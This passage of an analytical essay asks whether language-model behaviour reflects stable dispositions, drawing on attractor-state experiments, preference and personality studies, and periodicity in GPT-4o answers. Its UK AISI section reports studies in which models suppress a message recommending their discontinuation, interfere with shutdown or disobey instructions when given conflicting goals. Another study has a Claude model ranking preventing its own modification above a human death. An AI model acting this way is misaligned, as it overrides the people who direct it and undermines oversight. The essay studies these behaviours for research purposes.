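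Anthropic called this the "spiritual bliss" attractor state and wrote that it had not trained the model to behave this way. In *Claude Finds God*, an Asterisk interview with Anthropic staff, the researcher who set up the experiments recalls that basically all the conversations followed the same path, with some differences in where they ended.

Opus 4 also reached the state in automated safety tests, where it had a task or a role, sometimes a harmful one. It did so within 50 turns in about 13% of those conversations. In one, the model began by planning a criminal network with darknet nodes and kill switches, and ended with "The gateless gate stands open." A prompt about complete freedom might well lead the model to philosophy, but it can't be the only cause, since these conversations started very differently.

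Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes 200 conversations for each of several models. Each conversation lasted 30 turns and started from some version of "You may act freely in this open-ended context". The bliss state was where 32% of Opus 4.1's conversations ended, but no conversations by models from the 4.5 generation onwards ended there. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 usually finished by exchanging single emoji (66% and 57% of conversations, respectively). Mythos Preview stayed coherent more often, but 55% of its conversations ended in circular discussion of why the conversation couldn't end.

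The topics changed too, with consciousness the main topic in 72% of Sonnet 4's conversations but in fewer than 5% of those by Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. Claude Haiku 4.5 most often discussed the conversation itself (50%), a habit Ko and Geiping also found in its debates about zoos and the death penalty. Two groups gave the same model very different instructions and got the same unusual behaviour. This is better evidence of a disposition in the weights than any single end state, because neither set of instructions is likely to explain both results.

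The contents lists of two later Anthropic system cards include no section on self-interactions. One card, published in June, covers Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The other, *System Card* (2026), published in September, covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. It is therefore unclear whether these models also struggle to finish a conversation.

Many of the end states may occur because the experiment requires each copy to reply. When Anthropic let copies of Opus 4 end the conversation at any time, the copies ended it after about seven turns. By then they had discussed consciousness and thanked each other, but they usually stopped before using Sanskrit or falling silent. Two people who had to keep talking for another 23 turns after saying goodbye might also run out of words. A model with nothing left to add could produce emoji, blank messages and arguments about how to stop.

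Another test of Mythos Preview was closer to constant light than to a closed loop, because a user sent it the word "hi" over and over. According to Anthropic, the model was confused by the repetition for about seven turns. It then chose a way of entertaining itself, often a serial story, and built it up over 50 to 100 turns, frequently with a climax at a round number. Its replies eventually shrank to an emoji or a "hi". The user's message never changed, so this sequence must have come from the model and the growing record of its own replies. Earlier models reacted differently in informal one-off tests. Claude Opus 4 offered a fun fact about each number, and Claude Sonnet 3.5 said it would stop responding and then did.

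### A model's own text as a cue

The main objection to all these experiments is that a closed loop replaces the researcher's cues with the model's own text, so it doesn't remove cues. Astral Codex Ten's *The Claude Bliss Attractor* compares the bliss state to games of Chinese whispers with AI art, which tend to end in grotesque caricatures. On this explanation, each copy adds a little to the bias in the one before. The volunteers at Andechs who switched their own lamps affected their body clocks in a similar way.

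A simple model shows how large the effect can be. Let x measure how far a text leans towards some theme, such as spirituality. Suppose that each reply keeps a fraction a of the lean in the previous text and adds a small amount b of its own:

xₙ₊₁ = a·xₙ + b.

If the conversation starts with no lean at all, then after n replies

xₙ = b(1 − aⁿ)/(1 − a).

With b = 1 and a = 0.95, the lean is 1 after the first reply, 6 after seven replies and 16 after thirty. If a user keeps bringing the conversation back to a tax return, so that a is only 0.5, the lean never exceeds 2 with the same b. A tendency that nobody would notice in ordinary use can therefore dominate a long conversation between two copies.

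Ordinary use of Opus 4 is consistent with this. Anthropic screened 250,000 conversations between real users and an early version of the model, and found signs of extreme happiness in 1,787. About 4% of those, roughly 70 conversations, were in a group about recursive philosophical exploration of consciousness. That is fewer than three in every 10,000 conversations screened. The figure is only a rough guide, because the screening would have missed calmer discussions of consciousness, but it is far below 90%.

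Closed loops also exaggerate differences between models, so they are sensitive tests of whether two models differ but poor measures of how much the difference matters. The first replies of two models with b = 0.1 and b = −0.1 would be almost indistinguishable, but with a = 0.95 one model would drift towards 2 and the other towards −2. Someone who compared only their end states would think the models had very different characters.

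Amplification alone would not send most runs the same way. If b is zero, a conversation that starts neutral stays neutral unless random variation moves it, and that variation would send some runs one way and some the other. When most of 200 runs go the same way, a consistent push must be coming from the weights or from something else all the runs share, such as the instruction. Comparing models separates these two sources. Opus 4.1 and the 4.5 generation had the same kind of open-ended prompt and the same number of turns, but only Opus 4.1 reached the bliss state. If Anthropic ran them all with the same settings, the difference must lie in the models. So the end state is evidence about the weights, mainly about which way a model drifts when nobody corrects it.

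An experiment by Szeider gives some idea of how much the weights and the accumulated text each affect a model's behaviour. After the tenth cycle, he replaced the model in each agent with another one, which inherited the whole history as if it were its own. He then asked the agent to rate its own experience from 1 (none) to 10 (as rich as a human's). Grok 4's average rating was 1.0 with its own histories and 9.3 with Claude Sonnet 4's. GPT-5 also averaged 1.0 with its own histories, but only 3.7 with Sonnet's.

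These ratings are poor evidence about experience, since Grok's changed so much with the text it was given. But they show that inherited text can override what a model would otherwise say about itself, and that models differ in how easily this happens. Grok and GPT-5 had the same histories and the same question, so the difference between 9.3 and 3.7 comes from the models. In the equation above, a, like b, therefore depends partly on the weights.

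## Experiments that vary the cue instead of removing it

An empty prompt and a closed loop both leave some cues in place. Other experiments change the cues on purpose and record how much the behaviour changes with them. Sleep researchers did much the same when they put people on 28-hour days.

### Dividing the variation

In a crossed design, every model meets every context, with several runs of each combination. The analysis then splits each measured rate into parts:

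rate = overall average + model effect + context effect + interaction + noise.

The model effect is the difference between one model's average over all contexts and the overall average. The context effect is the difference between one context's average over all models and the overall average. The interaction is the part specific to one combination of model and context, and the noise is chance variation between runs. A variance share is the fraction of the total variance due to one of these parts.

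Suppose model A adds a safety warning to its answers at a rate of 0.7 in one context and 0.6 in another, while model B's rates are 0.5 and 0.4. The models average 0.65 and 0.45. Each is 0.1 away from the overall average of 0.55, so the variance between models is 0.1² = 0.01. The contexts average 0.6 and 0.5, each 0.05 away from the overall average, so the variance between contexts is 0.05² = 0.0025. The models differ by the same amount in both contexts, so there is no interaction, and the model accounts for 0.01/0.0125, or 80%, of the total variance.

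If the rates in the second context were instead 0.2 for model A and 0.0 for model B, model A would still add warnings 20 percentage points more often than model B in both contexts, so the variance between models would still be 0.01. But the contexts would average 0.6 and 0.1, and the variance between them would be 0.0625. The model's share would fall to 0.01/0.0725, or about 14%.

| Rates in the second context (A, B) | Model's share | Context's share | Interaction's share |
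|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.4 | 80% | 20% | 0% |
| 0.2, 0.0 | 14% | 86% | 0% |
| 0.4, 0.6 | 0% | 20% | 80% |

The gap between the models is the same in the first and second rows, but the researcher picked a more extreme context for the second. A variance share therefore describes a particular set of models in a particular set of contexts. A researcher can raise the model's share by choosing similar contexts, or lower it by including a context that forces every model to behave the same way.

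In the last row, the model's share is zero because both models average 0.55. But the second context makes model A add fewer warnings and model B add more. Both models received the same text, so only their weights can explain why they reacted in opposite ways. The interaction therefore depends on the weights, just as the model effect does.

A context changes a model's behaviour only through the weights, so even the context's share of the variance depends on them. An 86% share means that differences in context account for 86% of the variance in behaviour, not that the context produces 86% of the behaviour. Similarly, if a set of rectangles differ mainly in width, width accounts for most of the differences in area, even though no rectangle's area can be divided into a part that comes from its width and a part that comes from its height.

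The experimenter also has to measure noise, or it will be counted in the other shares. With 100 runs per combination, chance alone gives each rate in the first row a variance of about 0.0024, almost as much as the variance of 0.0025 between the contexts.

*EigenBench* reports a split of this kind for kindness. Five models each answered everyday questions under five system prompts. One was neutral, and the others asked for a utilitarian, Taoist, empathetic or corporate assistant. The 25 combinations judged one another's answers without knowing which combination had written them. The persona prompt accounted for 79% of the variance in the scores and the model for 21%, which *EigenBench* takes as a sign that models have dispositions that persist across prompts.

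That conclusion needs more support. The calculation attributes all the variance not explained by the five models' averages to the persona, so the 79% includes the interaction between model and persona. Even if the 25 scores were shuffled at random, differences between models would account for 4/24 of the variance on average, or about 17%. Judging the observed 21% therefore requires separating the persona's effect from the interaction. If the interaction makes up 20 points of the 79, the differences between models are probably real, but if it makes up 50, chance could easily have produced them. The choice of personas also affects the result, since an empathetic and a corporate assistant are likely to differ a lot in kindness.

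*EigenBench* compared models without personas on three sets of questions, and Gemini 2.5 Pro came first each time. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 62 Elo points above Grok 4 on questions from Reddit, but 99 points below it on questions that volunteers wrote for a chatbot. Anyone using only one of these sets would have drawn the wrong conclusion about which of the two is generally kinder.

### Are a model's values stable?

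In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) make the best-known case for stable values. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth, and asked 23 models to choose the outcome they preferred from each pair shown. They presented each pair in both orders so that a habit of answering "A" would cancel out.

To turn the choices into values, they assumed that each outcome x has a utility that varies from one question to the next around a mean μ(x), with variance s²(x). Then

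P(model prefers x to y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(s²(x) + s²(y)) ),

where Φ is the cumulative bell curve. If the means differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the model picks x 84% of the time. The better this equation predicts choices that the researchers held back, the more the model behaves as if it had a single ranking of outcomes.

The fit improved with model size. Larger models also had fewer circular preferences, such as preferring x to y, y to z, and z to x. Random choices would produce a circle in 25% of sets of three options, and the largest models did so in less than 1%. Mazeika and colleagues also asked open questions, such as which painting a model would save from a fire in a museum. The largest models named the option with their highest utility more than 60% of the time, so the rankings also predict answers to open questions, not just choices between "A" and "B".

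Their most startling results were exchange rates. They fitted the utility of N units of something with the curve

U(N) = a·ln N + b

and calculated how many units of one thing a model treats as equal to a given number of another. On this measure, GPT-4o valued one Japanese life as much as roughly ten American lives.

Mazeika and colleagues checked whether the utilities depended on the prompt. They translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, rephrased them, relabelled the options, and placed the questions after long stretches of unrelated code. The utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini hardly changed.

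None of these variations changes the model's task. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) therefore asked five models to make choices while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a vlog script. In a fifth, neutral condition, the models received only the question. Each model could reason for up to 768 tokens before choosing. The researchers collected more than 1.2 million choices.

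In the first half of the study, the models compared 15 countries on six questions, such as which has better vibes or a higher life expectancy. For 37% of the comparisons between two contexts, the choices differed significantly. Rewording the prompt produced a significant difference in only 10% of comparisons and changing the sampling temperature in 5%, which is about what chance would produce. (Trhlik and colleagues ran these two controls only on Llama 3.3 70B, but its figure for contexts was also 37%.)

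The second half repeated the utility measurements with 50 outcomes. The overall order was very stable, with an average rank correlation of 0.96 between pairs of contexts (1 means identical orders). But 61% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts. In a school essay, for example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing the modification of an AI above preventing one death for six of the seven world regions where the death could occur. It did so for two regions in the vlog script and for none in the other three contexts.

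The exchange rates changed much more than the order. Trhlik and colleagues calculated these rates by setting the utility of "no change" to zero and dividing one outcome's utility by another's. For the median pair of outcomes, the ratio was 2.47 times as large in one context as in another. A ratio can change without the order changing. If saving a life has a utility of 3 and a million dollars has a utility of 2, the ratio is 1.5. If the utility of the money falls to 1, the ratio doubles to 3, but saving a life still ranks higher.

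The figure of 2.47 probably exaggerates the problem. Some of the ratios divide by utilities close to zero, which makes them very sensitive to small changes. If a trivial outcome's utility goes from 0.1 to 0.25, every ratio that divides by it shrinks by a factor of 2.5. The measure also takes the largest and smallest of five estimates, so noise can only increase it. A better figure is the value of human life relative to a large sum of money, which varied by a factor of 1.89 at the median.

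Exchange rates in numbers of lives, however, could be even less stable than these ratios. On the logarithmic curve, the number of units needed to reach a utility u is exp((u − b)/a). With a = 0.5, lowering b by 0.5 multiplies that number by about 2.7. An exchange rate such as ten lives for one therefore magnifies small shifts in utility, while a preference for curing a disease over receiving a kayak does not.

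Trhlik and colleagues conclude that preferences and exchange rates depend on the context as well as the model. Their evidence is good for exchange rates, but their own correlation of 0.96 still supports a stable overall order of preferences. That order is less useful for telling models apart, though, because Mazeika and colleagues found that the utilities of larger models resemble one another. They attribute this to overlapping training data. For example, nearly any text about nuclear war would teach a model that nuclear war is bad.

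A harder problem is that these preferences may not be the model's own. A speechwriter can draft speeches for two rival parties without changing their own vote. A model that writes a vlog script is also writing for someone else, the person who will read it out, so its choice may reflect its guess about that person. Trhlik and colleagues admit that they can't separate a change in preferences from a change in what the model thinks the user expects. The difference matters a great deal for attributing values to the weights, though hardly at all for predicting the script.

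The models' answers in the neutral condition differed from their average across contexts. On subjective questions about countries, all five models favoured richer countries more than average in the neutral condition and less than average in the vlog script. In the utility measurements, neutral was the second most unusual context after Reddit. The models' reasoning in the neutral condition was formal and heavily hedged, much like a school essay. Just as no light level was neutral for Aschoff's finches, a question without a surrounding task is still a context. An experimenter who removes the task and reports the remaining preferences as the model's underlying values may be reporting an outlier.

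### Response bias

A tendency can be internal and persistent without being the trait a test is supposed to measure. Many studies give models personality questionnaires written for people, with statements such as "I worry about things" and a scale from 1 (disagree) to 5 (agree). A model that answers 4 may be describing a worrier, or it may have a response bias, which here would be a tendency to choose high numbers regardless of the statement.

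Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, separated the two with a method from human psychology. Good questionnaires contain forward items, such as "I worry about things", and reverse items, such as "I keep my cool", with which a worrier would disagree. Let m be the middle of the scale, θ the respondent's level of the trait and b the respondent's bias towards high or low numbers. Meyer and colleagues write an answer as

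answer = m + k(θ − m) + b + noise,

where k is +1 for a forward item and −1 for a reverse item. Over many items, the noise averages out, which leaves

average forward answer = θ + b,
average reverse answer = 2m − θ + b.

On a scale from 1 to 5, the midpoint m is 3. A worrier without bias (θ = 4, b = 0) averages 4 on the forward items and 2 on the reverse items. A respondent with no particular tendency to worry but a bias towards high numbers (θ = 3, b = 1) averages 4 on both. A questionnaire with only forward items would give both respondents the same score. With both kinds of item, half the difference between the averages (forward minus reverse) is θ − m, and half their sum is m + b.

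The same equations show what makes respondents differ from one another. If they differ mainly in the trait, those with high forward averages will have low reverse averages, and the correlation ρ between the two will be negative. If they differ mainly in bias, both averages will be high or both low, and ρ will be positive. The covariance of the two averages is Var(b) − Var(θ), and each average has a variance of Var(θ) + Var(b), so

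bias share = Var(b) / (Var(θ) + Var(b)) = (1 + ρ)/2.

Meyer and colleagues gave a 300-item questionnaire to 56 models and compared the results with those of 20,993 people. For neuroticism, the trait that includes worrying, ρ was −0.82 in people and +0.68 in models, which puts the bias share at 9% for people and 84% for models. Across the questionnaire's five traits, bias accounted for 9–16% of the differences between people and 81–90% of the differences between models.

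Each question went to the model in a separate call at a sampling temperature of zero, so neither earlier answers nor random sampling can explain the result. Sycophancy doesn't explain it well either, because some models leaned towards agreement and others towards disagreement. The bias was also stable within each model, especially across similar questionnaires.

Such a bias would pass a free-running test. Given a questionnaire with only forward items and an otherwise empty context, a model with b = 1 would produce the same high score for worrying each time. The cause would be internal and the score would persist, but the model would have no special tendency to worry. Psychologists usually check a questionnaire by testing whether answers to different items agree, but this would not catch the mistake. Across 29 questionnaires and tasks, Meyer and colleagues found that models' answers agreed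 well when nearly all the items pointed the same way, but that agreement fell to about zero when half pointed each way.

The bias share depends on the set of models, just as the shares in the table depend on the set of contexts. If post-training had made all 56 models equally calm, Var(θ) would be zero and the bias share would be 100%, even though calmness would be a genuine disposition of every model. The models actually clustered near the middle of the trait scales, so this didn't happen here. But 46 of the 56 were open models with between 1 and 70 billion weights, and five of those gave the same number to every question. Without these five, the bias share is still roughly 78–87%. The ten commercial models had about half the average bias of the open ones, but more than twice that of the average human profile.

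Models' descriptions of themselves may also differ from their behaviour in ways that reverse items can't correct. In *EigenBench*, Grok 4 gave itself full marks for kindness but came sixth of eight when models judged actual answers. Claude Sonnet 4 gave itself the lowest marks of the eight but came third.

Questionnaire scores can be unstable as well as biased. Tosato, Helbling and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, collected more than two million answers to personality questionnaires from 25 open models. Reordering the questions could shift the scores a lot. Even models with more than 400 billion weights had standard deviations above 0.3 on five-point scales. Letting a model reason first or see the earlier conversation sometimes made its scores vary more. Questionnaires adapted for language models were no more stable than those written for people.

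If a model's scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 3.5 and a standard deviation of 0.3, 95% of them will fall between 2.9 and 4.1. Whether that is stable enough to be useful depends on how much models differ. If their true averages have a standard deviation of 0.6, differences between models account for 0.36/(0.36 + 0.09), or 80%, of the variance in scores. If that standard deviation is only 0.3, they account for 50%.

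Unstable questionnaire scores may result from the questionnaire itself, so they are not enough to show, as Tosato and colleagues infer, that current models lack the architectural foundations for consistent behaviour. Models also differ in how sensitive they are to question order. In *CAPE* (2025), reordering the questions hardly changed the personality profiles of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo but considerably changed those of Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B.

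Stable scores can come from a stable prompt. In *Stable Personas* (2026), models assigned a persona kept describing themselves as the prompt required during long conversations, while their behaviour drifted away from it. Their self-descriptions changed by an average of 0.2 points or less between the sixth and eighteenth turns, but observers' ratings of the strongest personas fell by about 3 to 4 points over the conversation, depending on how the prompt described the persona.

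### Ratings of 100,000 words

Even if personality scores mostly reflect response bias, models may still differ in how they judge particular things. Kriegmair and Wulff (2026) looked for such differences in *Machine individuality*. They had ten open models rate more than 100,000 words on 14 qualities, including how pleasant, exciting, moral, and masculine or feminine each word is. Each model rated every word five times on each quality, which produced 74.9 million ratings.

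For each quality, they split every rating into five parts:

rating = overall average + word + model + (model × word) + noise.

The word term captures what the models' ratings have in common, for instance that "funeral" is rated less pleasant than "holiday". The model term is a response bias, such as a tendency to give high numbers. The model × word interaction is positive when a model rates a word higher than the other two terms predict.

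On average, shared judgements of the words accounted for 32.1% of the variance and model-specific judgements for 16.9%. Bias and noise accounted for the rest. The model-specific share ranged from 4.8% for pleasantness to 34.0% for associations with gender. In simulated data without any interaction, the model-specific share stayed below 0.04%, so chance can't explain these results.

A model's deviations on 13 of the qualities also predicted its deviations on the fourteenth, between 1.7 and 3.4 times as well as other models' deviations did. For example, a model that rates the word "thunder" as unusually exciting may also give it an unusual rating for loudness.

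This result is compatible with Meyer and colleagues' result, although the two look like opposites. A personality score averages the answers to dozens of items, and Meyer and colleagues' equation treats a model's peculiar reaction to one item as noise. The averaging removes most of what Kriegmair and Wulff set out to measure. Two models could have the same average for neuroticism and answer nearly every item differently.

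The 16.9% also depends on the design. The models answered at a sampling temperature of 1, which adds noise, and with less noise, every other share would have been larger. The experiment also used only one prompt for each quality, so it can't distinguish a model's lasting view of "thunder" from its reaction to the word in that rating task. Kriegmair and Wulff leave open whether the deviations persist in other contexts and whether they predict anything a model does besides rating words.

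### Changing one feature of a situation at a time

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has applied this approach to behaviour that matters more than word ratings. In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) studied unsanctioned behaviour, meaning actions that break norms or go against what people intend. They built 11 simulated workplaces in which a model could behave this way. In one, an employee asks the model to send an email opposing a rushed purchase of computer chips, and the unsanctioned act is not sending it. In another, the model sorts messages for a chief executive and can suppress one that recommends discontinuing the AI.

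Within these workplaces they varied 12 features independently. Six were "strategic", because they affect whether misbehaving would serve a goal. They included whether the system prompt gives the model a goal, whether that goal conflicts with what the people want, and whether someone will review its actions. The other six included the date, the amount of irrelevant material, and an explicit instruction not to do anything people would disapprove of. The team ran 23 models for a total of 628,653 samples and fitted the equation

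odds of unsanctioned behaviour = exp(b + c₁ + c₂ + … + c₁₂),

where the odds are p/(1 − p) for a behaviour with probability p, b is a baseline, and each c depends on the setting of one feature.

Odds suit rare behaviour better than percentages do. Raising a rate from 1% to 2% roughly doubles the odds, and so does raising it from 33% to 50%, although the first change adds 1 percentage point and the second adds 17. Two models can therefore react equally to a cue on one scale and unequally on the other, so a researcher who reports an interaction has to say which scale they used.

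Järviniemi and colleagues measured how well the six strategic features predict behaviour on their own and how much they add when the other six are already included. They averaged the two figures and divided by what all 12 features explain together. For most models, the strategic features' share was between 30% and 70%. UK AISI's *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?* calls this split somewhat arbitrary, because other features might have produced a different one.

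The effects of single features are more informative. Giving the model a goal, or a goal that conflicted with people's aims, increased unsanctioned behaviour in 92% of the cases where it had a significant effect. This held across many models and workplaces, so it is unlikely to be a quirk of one prompt. Whether the misbehaviour would achieve anything had only a small effect, which is some evidence that the models were not mainly weighing consequences. However, the researchers caution that they signalled this feature more subtly than the conflicts, so the models may have missed it.

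Irrelevant material increased unsanctioned behaviour in Anthropic's models, reduced it in Meta's, and made almost no difference to Google's. This resembles the last row of the table, in which models react to the same change in opposite ways. Averaged over all the model families, the effect would have looked negligible.

A model can react reliably to a cue for a harmless reason. In the chip-buying scenario, Anthropic's Claude 4.5 models almost always sent the email when there was no conflict of goals and often failed to send it when there was one. The transcripts showed that they had often stopped to ask the employee for clarification, which disobeys an urgent request but is also what a careful assistant might do.

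The way the team developed the scenarios could also have biased the results. The first versions produced almost no unsanctioned behaviour, so the researchers adjusted them until some appeared. If a scenario includes a threat to shut the model down and is adjusted only until the model misbehaves, removing the threat will probably reduce the misbehaviour, but so would many other changes to such a finely tuned scenario. The team therefore tested each adjustment on random combinations of features and on randomly chosen models. This makes the comparisons between features fairer, but the scenarios are still unusual, and some models' reasoning included statements that they were being tested.

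Järviniemi and colleagues also explain why changes in behaviour can be more informative than rates. Suppose a new model rarely interferes when someone tries to shut it down. It may have little tendency to preserve itself, or it may be reluctant to interfere with anything people have set up. The two explanations predict different behaviour if the threat is something other than a shutdown. A researcher can begin to distinguish them by comparing cases in which interference would save the model with cases in which it would make no difference. A minimal prompt doesn't allow this comparison because it contains nothing to interfere with.

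A free run measures p(B | c₀, w), while varying a cue measures the difference p(B | c₁, w) − p(B | c₂, w), where the two contexts differ only in that cue. When the behaviour is a response, this difference is much closer to what people mean by a disposition than the free-run probability is. Varying the cue also reveals cues that affect every model in the same way, which comparing models in one context would miss.

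A model's reactions to prompts can give some indication of how it will respond to changes in its weights. Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, raised one trait at a time, from a list of 24, using either system prompts or fine-tuning on 50 examples, and measured how the other traits changed. The side effects of prompting and fine-tuning correlated at 0.58, so traits that rose together under a cue tended to rise together under training. The best predictor, at 0.71, was the same fine-tuning on other models. Putting eight examples in the prompt predicted poorly (0.16) for the one post-trained model tested, so not every kind of cue is informative.

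All these experiments are limited to cues that someone thinks to test. The invented Model A skips the final check of its work mainly when a prompt mentions a deadline. None of the 12 features in the Institute's study is a deadline, so an evaluator could vary all of them without finding out why Model A skips the check.

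## Observation of deployed systems over days and months

A researcher can look for cues that nobody thought to test by sending a model exactly the same prompt for months and checking whether its behaviour changes. This is also closer to the practice of chronobiologists, who record an organism for days or weeks.

### One physics question for three months

Tschisgale and Wulff (2026), in *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, asked GPT-4o the same physics question ten times every three hours from 5 August to 31 October 2025. They used one dated version of the model, one system prompt and a sampling temperature of 1. They collected 6,930 answers, with one interruption of about a day caused by a technical failure.

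The question came from the German Physics Olympiad and concerned how long two batteries can power two bulbs in different circuits. Only one of its four statements is correct. GPT-4o earned a quarter of a point for each statement it judged correctly, so scores could range from 0 to 1. The average was 0.632, and scores did not drift up or down.

Tschisgale and Wulff averaged each set of ten answers and ran a Fourier analysis, which treats a series as a sum of waves and measures the strength of each. Six waves passed their significance test, with periods of 7.3 days, 5.5 days, 30.9 hours, 21.0 hours, 9.6 hours and 8.6 hours. Together they explained 20.3% of the variance in the averaged series. Each moved the score by only about 0.015 in either direction, but when they lined up, the swing from peak to trough was 0.139, or about 14% of the scale.

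None of the six has a period of 24 hours. Tschisgale and Wulff explain this with a daily rhythm whose strength changes over the week. Let f_d be one cycle per day, f_w one cycle per week, and m the strength of the weekly change. Then

[1 + m·cos(2πf_w t)] · cos(2πf_d t) = cos(2πf_d t) + (m/2)·cos(2π(f_d + f_w)t) + (m/2)·cos(2π(f_d − f_w)t).

The last two terms have frequencies of 8/7 and 6/7 cycles per day, or periods of 21.0 and 28.0 hours. The study found periods of 21.0 and 30.9 hours. Tschisgale and Wulff attribute the mismatch to the coarse spacing of the frequencies they could measure and to leakage, the spread of a wave's power into neighbouring frequencies. But they also measured power at periods of about 27.6 and 29.2 hours, and a 28-hour wave should have shown up more strongly at either of those than at 30.9.

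The missing 24-hour wave is a bigger problem, because it is the first term on the right of the equation. If the daily rhythm only grows and shrinks over the week (m no greater than 1), the 24-hour wave is at least twice as high as each of the other two. It can disappear only if the daily rhythm reverses for part of the week, so that the hours with the best answers on some days have the worst answers on others.

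### Is there a rhythm at all?

Tschisgale and Wulff tested for chance by shuffling the series 1,000 times. They counted a wave as significant if it was stronger than in 95% of the shuffles. But they applied this test separately to about 87 frequencies, so about four would pass on average in a series with no rhythm. Six or more would pass roughly one time in four, even if the frequencies were independent of one another.

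The published figures also leave little room for a rhythm. Single answers had a standard deviation of 0.260, so the luck of the draw gives an average of ten answers a variance of about

0.260² / 10 = 0.0068.

The total variance of the averaged series is about 0.0069, calculated from the strengths of the six waves and their 20.3% share of the variance. Random sampling therefore accounts for nearly all of it. If a fifth of the variance were really periodic, the total should have been above 0.008.

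As with Cole's unicorn, the same analysis might find just as much rhythm in random numbers. The data are public, so anyone could count how often a shuffled series yields six significant waves, or fit the waves to the first half of the record and see whether they predict the second. Until someone does, a rhythm in GPT-4o is possible but not established.

Even if the rhythm in these data is real, it may be limited to answers to the one question tested. Tschisgale and Wulff chose a question that GPT-4o solved only some of the time, which makes changes easier to see but probably also makes them larger than usual. They say that other tasks and other providers' models need testing.

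### Where a real rhythm would come from

Aschoff took his finch's 22-hour period as evidence of an internal clock. Even if the model's 21.0-hour rhythm is real, it is not the same kind of evidence, because a model computes nothing between calls and so has no clock to run at its own pace. A daily and a weekly cycle together produce a period of 21.0 hours. The week is a human convention with no counterpart in the Earth's rotation or orbit, so a chronobiologist who found a weekly cycle in a supposedly constant laboratory would suspect that people in the building were causing it.

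Tschisgale and Wulff suspect that the variation comes from other users' demand. When many people send requests at once, a provider may save computing power by shortening prompts or switching to a compressed version of the model, and the answers may get worse. They did not test this, but they cite earlier work in which use peaked during working hours and on weekdays, and *A Year in LLM Serving* (2026) reports a recurring weekly pattern in requests to one platform. However, if servers are busier by day than by night all week, with a smaller difference at weekends, load should produce a strong 24-hour cycle, which Tschisgale and Wulff did not find.

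At least one provider, Anthropic, says it never lowers the quality of its models because of demand, time of day or server load (quoted in Willison, 2025). This is the company's own account, and it does not cover GPT-4o, which belongs to OpenAI.

Load can change an answer even when the provider isn't trying to save money. Servers process several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers. The order matters because computers round after each addition. With three significant digits, 1.00 + 0.004 rounds to 1.00, and adding another 0.004 changes nothing. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.008, and the total rounds to 1.01. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains that a user who repeats a prompt can get a different answer for this reason alone.

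Other people's requests are therefore part of the experimental conditions. But a rounding difference is about as likely to turn a wrong answer into a right one as the reverse, so batching should scatter the scores more than it shifts their average. That makes it a poor explanation for a daily rhythm in quality.

### What changes behind an identical prompt

Many chat templates also add today's date to the prompt that a researcher sends. Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh (2026), in *The Date You Didn't Set*, ran six open models on four benchmarks, changing only this date. The models always picked the most probable token, so random sampling played no part. When the researchers compared two dates from 2024 to 2026, a median of 6.6% of the answers switched between right and wrong. Moving the date by one day switched 4.3%, about as many as changing the batch size (4.2%).

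The overall scores moved much less, by a median of 2.3 percentage points, because most of the switches cancelled out. A researcher who tracked only the overall score might conclude that nothing had changed, even though results on a single question, which Tschisgale and Wulff tracked, could jump from one day to the next. None of the eleven evaluation systems that Zahran and colleagues examined fixes the date by default.

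In *Dating the Model*, Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues (2026) tried every date in 2024 on nine models. The gap between a model's best and worst dates reached 6 percentage points on multiple-choice questions and 14 on mathematics problems. These figures overstate the differences a researcher would normally encounter, because the best and worst of 366 dates will be far apart even if most dates hardly differ. For Llama 3.1 8B on one large benchmark, the standard deviation across dates was only about half a point.

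Hosted models can receive a date even when the user leaves the system prompt empty. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 gave the correct date with an empty system prompt. They tested it from 3 to 9 December 2025, and its accuracy on 198 difficult science questions varied by up to 4 percentage points, or about eight questions. They ran each day's test twice and the scores matched every time, so the date is the most likely cause of the variation. Qwen3's own template contains no date, but the model still gave the correct date when they accessed it through OpenRouter, which passes requests on to various hosts.

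If OpenAI also adds the date to requests for GPT-4o, Tschisgale and Wulff's prompt changed every day. That could make one day's scores differ from the next day's, but a date that stays the same from morning to evening can't produce a rhythm within the day.

Faults in the service can also change behaviour, even when users' prompts stay the same. In August and early September 2025, while Tschisgale and Wulff were collecting data from OpenAI, three bugs were degrading the answers of Anthropic's Claude. InfoQ (2025) places the bugs in the infrastructure, request routing and software compilation, and reports that 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 were affected in the worst hour. In April 2026, Fortune (2026) reported more complaints, this time about the programming tool Claude Code, and Anthropic again traced the problems to technical causes.

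Repeating an identical prompt therefore does not keep conditions constant, because the date, the batch, the hardware and the software can all change. Unlike the daily cues that Frank Brown proposed, several of these changes are known to occur and to affect the result.

### The control that would decide

The decisive experiment would run the same weights on isolated hardware and on a busy commercial service. A researcher would fix the date, software and batch size on the isolated machine, which nobody else would use, and ask both copies the same question at the same times, every three hours for three months. If only the copy on the commercial service showed a daily and weekly rhythm, the rhythm would come from the service. Tschisgale and Wulff propose a similar comparison. Only OpenAI could arrange it for GPT-4o, whose weights are not public, but anyone with suitable hardware could do it with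 an open model.

The experiment would need to average more than ten answers at a time. The average of ten answers has a random error of about 0.08, roughly five times the height of the strongest of the six waves. With 100 answers, the error falls to 0.026.

A rhythm that disappears on the isolated machine could have come from load, from the date or from some other feature of the service. To test load alone, the researcher could adapt the forced desynchrony method by sending the isolated machine artificial traffic that rises and falls every 20 hours. If the scores followed a 20-hour cycle, load would be the cause, because nothing in the human day or week has that period.

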